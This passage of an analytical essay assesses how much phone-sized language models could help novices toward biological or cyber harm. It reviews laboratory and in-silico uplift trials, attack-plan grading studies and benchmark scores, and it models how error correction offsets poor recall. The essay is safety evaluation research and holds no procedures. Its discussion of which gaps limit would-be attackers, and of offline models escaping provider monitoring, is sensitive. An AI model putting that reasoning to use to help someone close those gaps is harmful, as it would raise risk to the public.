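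The research organizations SecureBio and RAND later analysed participants' conversations from the same trial. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding participants back.

The opposite view is that anyone can look up facts, while skill in planning, adaptation and troubleshooting is scarce. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that a model can find obscure details faster than a literature search, but argues that most of the difficult steps need laboratory skill and a feel for troubleshooting that takes years to develop.

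The Frontier Model Forum also ranks skills above facts, but it is worried while Olvera is fairly reassured, because they mean different skills. Olvera means what people do with their hands and eyes, which a chatbot can't do for them. The Forum means reasoning, which developers can copy from a large model into a small one. A phone-sized model could list the likely causes of a failed yeast culture, but its user would still have to keep the equipment sterile.

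### Ten facts in a row

A simple calculation shows why missing facts could matter so much. Suppose a task needs ten facts, and getting any one of them wrong ruins it. If a model recalls each fact with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

P = p¹⁰.

The chance of success is 35% at 90% recall and 0.6% at 60% recall, so cutting recall by a third reduces the chance of success almost 60-fold. Olvera similarly calculates that seven physical steps, each with a 50% chance of success, have less than a 1% chance of all succeeding.

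Phone-sized models recall widely taught facts roughly as well as the first of these cases assumes. But they recall less than 10% of the obscure facts in Li's middle tiers, so they would almost certainly fail a task that needed ten such facts from memory.

The calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. Errors aren't independent, because a model that has learned one fact about a subject has probably learned others. If a model scored 60% because it knew everything about 60% of yeast strains and nothing about the rest, it would get all ten facts right 60% of the time. Many tasks also tolerate small errors, as bread dough does when the kitchen is a few degrees too warm.

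More importantly, people can notice mistakes and correct them. Let d be the chance that the user notices a wrong fact, and c the chance that they then manage to correct it. The chance of ending up with the right fact becomes

q = p + (1 − p) · d · c,

and the chance of getting all ten right becomes q¹⁰. The value of d depends on how clearly errors show up and how much the user knows. The value of c depends on access to documents and on how well the user and the model can diagnose the problem. The table uses invented values for both.

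| Chance of noticing an error | Chance of correcting it | All ten right, 60% recall | All ten right, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.6% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 20% | 90% | 1.9% | 43% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 83% |

When errors mostly stay hidden, better documents and reasoning barely help the model with poor recall. Its chance of success rises from 1.2% to 1.9%, while the model with good recall succeeds about 40% of the time with or without them, so factual knowledge is the limiting factor in tasks like this. When errors show up quickly, reasoning can make up for much of the missing knowledge. The same improvement in correction then raises the poor-recall model's chance from 8% to 45%, which is more than the good-recall model achieves with no checking.

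This favours cyber over laboratory work, because a software error shows up much sooner than a failed culture and its cause is easier to trace. In a laboratory, each correction also uses materials and time. The advantage shrinks on a defended network, where an attacker may get only one attempt.

The result also depends on the user's expertise. A specialist who notices nine errors in ten can get good use out of an unreliable model, whereas a beginner may repeatedly act on its mistakes. But the specialist also needs less help.

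### Novices in a real laboratory

The calculation shows only what follows from the chosen numbers. Trials with people measure uplift more directly, though they can't cleanly separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that Torres describes. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that researchers use in gene therapy.

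Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Combining results from all the tasks gives a more sensitive estimate. People with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no uplift, so the data are compatible with no benefit or even a slight handicap. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team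 monitored.

How people used the models gives some support to both positions. One task required participants to choose exact DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often named the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The models seem to have lacked facts, or at least to have worked out the answers inaccurately. On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show technique.

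METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization where one of the trial's senior authors works, cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. The older *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had only about ten participants, too few to resolve this.

### Larger gains on written and coding tasks

Models helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some used several leading models and others used web search alone, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

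Access to models raised accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The table shows three of the tests.

| Test | Novices with search | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
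| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

In the last row, the advantage of having a model disappeared. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. This suggests that much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from finding and supplying information. The result isn't very firm, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models sometimes refused to help.

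Another finding in the same study suggests that reasoning matters more. In what participants wrote, corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common among those with models, while independent research hardly differed. But only 12% of participants said that catching errors was the most useful thing the models did, compared with 35% for explaining concepts and 25% for finding information. The 37-point estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67, and it relies on a language model to label the answers.

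Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. Knowing when to trust an answer is evidently a separate skill, and it would matter even more with a small model because it is wrong more often.

### Complete plans

Answering a question correctly is much easier than producing a plan in which every part works. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They had 527 non-experts write hypothetical attack plans. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased frontier model, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which method each participant had used.

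The researchers, most of them at Amazon, found no material uplift in biology. They found it only in the radiological scenarios, and say that changes made before release removed it. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Smaller benefits in biology are therefore possible.

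In biology, specialists still rated 19% of the sampled conversations as expert-level instruction or better. So a model can explain things well without noticeably improving its user's whole plan, as expected if a plan is only as good as its weakest part. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same gap across studies, with large gains in access to information but small, uncertain gains in carrying out a complete operation. Two earlier studies, by OpenAI and RAND, also found no significant advantage for models over the internet in planning, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

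Reflection AI tested two very large open models by asking 20 novices to write a plan for laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's own Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with five hours and no other sources. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores fit that conclusion, but the trial had no group using only a search engine, so it couldn't measure uplift over search.

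Evidence about people is most limited in cybersecurity, where feedback and documents should help most. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to capture-the-flag exercises who worked with an AI system. It suggests that such systems can give beginners structure and let them think about strategy earlier. But the newcomer was already a skilled IT professional, and a study of one person can't show how much the AI contributed.

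None of these studies measured what a phone-sized model adds. The controlled trials used leading commercial models or open ones with hundreds of billions of parameters. A phone-sized model would presumably help less, especially in a laboratory, where even the leading models of 2025 often gave wrong details. It might leave a novice worse off than a search engine would. In cyber, PrivEsc-LLM's results on practice machines make a real benefit more plausible, but nobody has tested that with novices.

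### Compared with search and larger open models

Almost everyone who has a phone-sized model can also use something better. What matters is therefore its marginal uplift:

marginal uplift = P(success with everything available) − P(success without the phone-sized model).

"Everything available" includes search engines, libraries and much larger open models, which people can use through online services or on rented computers. For someone willing to use those, the marginal uplift from a phone-sized model is probably close to zero. The larger models know more and reason better, so this person has little reason to choose the small one, whether facts or reasoning matter more for misuse.

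The difference in knowledge is large in chemistry. Reflection AI gave 13 open models WMDP's chemistry questions, and the best, GLM-5.3, scored 78.2%. Corrected for guessing, that is 71%, compared with 28% for Llama 3.2 3B.

The comparison with search alone is less one-sided. Early sceptics of AI biorisk argued that language models offered nothing people couldn't already find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting a model that puts all the information together with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Zhang and colleagues' results support Götting for large models. A small model can also put information together, but it contains fewer of the facts and may invent the missing ones. It would do better with short, relevant passages from documents the user has already found.

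Judging each release only by what it adds is dangerous because, if every developer does this, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no one has counted. Reflection AI, for example, rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because comparable open models already existed. This objection is stronger for the largest open models than for phone-sized ones, which are far less capable than other models people can already download.

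### Privacy and numbers

The best reply to this comparison is that a phone-sized model works offline, where no provider can monitor its use. Some people who would never send an incriminating question to an online service might ask a model on their own phone. Their realistic alternative may be a book or no source.

The privacy of a small local model is less useful if the model lacks the facts, because the user has to go back online to search for them. It is most useful to someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding or applying them, which is also where the model's reasoning matters most. In cyber misuse, an attacker has to connect to the target anyway, but it still matters that no provider can cut off the model.

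Wide distribution could also make a small uplift add up. The expected number of extra successes is

N · Δ,

where N is the number of people who would attempt harm and Δ is the average marginal uplift. A gain of 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 people produces as many extra successes as a gain of 10 points for ten people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about powerful AI in an essay that Transformer quotes: with enough malicious people given easy access, one of them will eventually act. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out in the same article that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. According to the article, those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources.

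N is much smaller than the number of phones, because it should include only people who intend harm and for whom the small model is better than the alternatives they would actually use. Even some of those who insist on privacy own a computer that can run a larger model. Gemma 4 31B needs about 16 GB for its weights at 4 bits, which fits on a well-equipped desktop. It succeeded in every run on the practice machine where PrivEsc-LLM usually failed.
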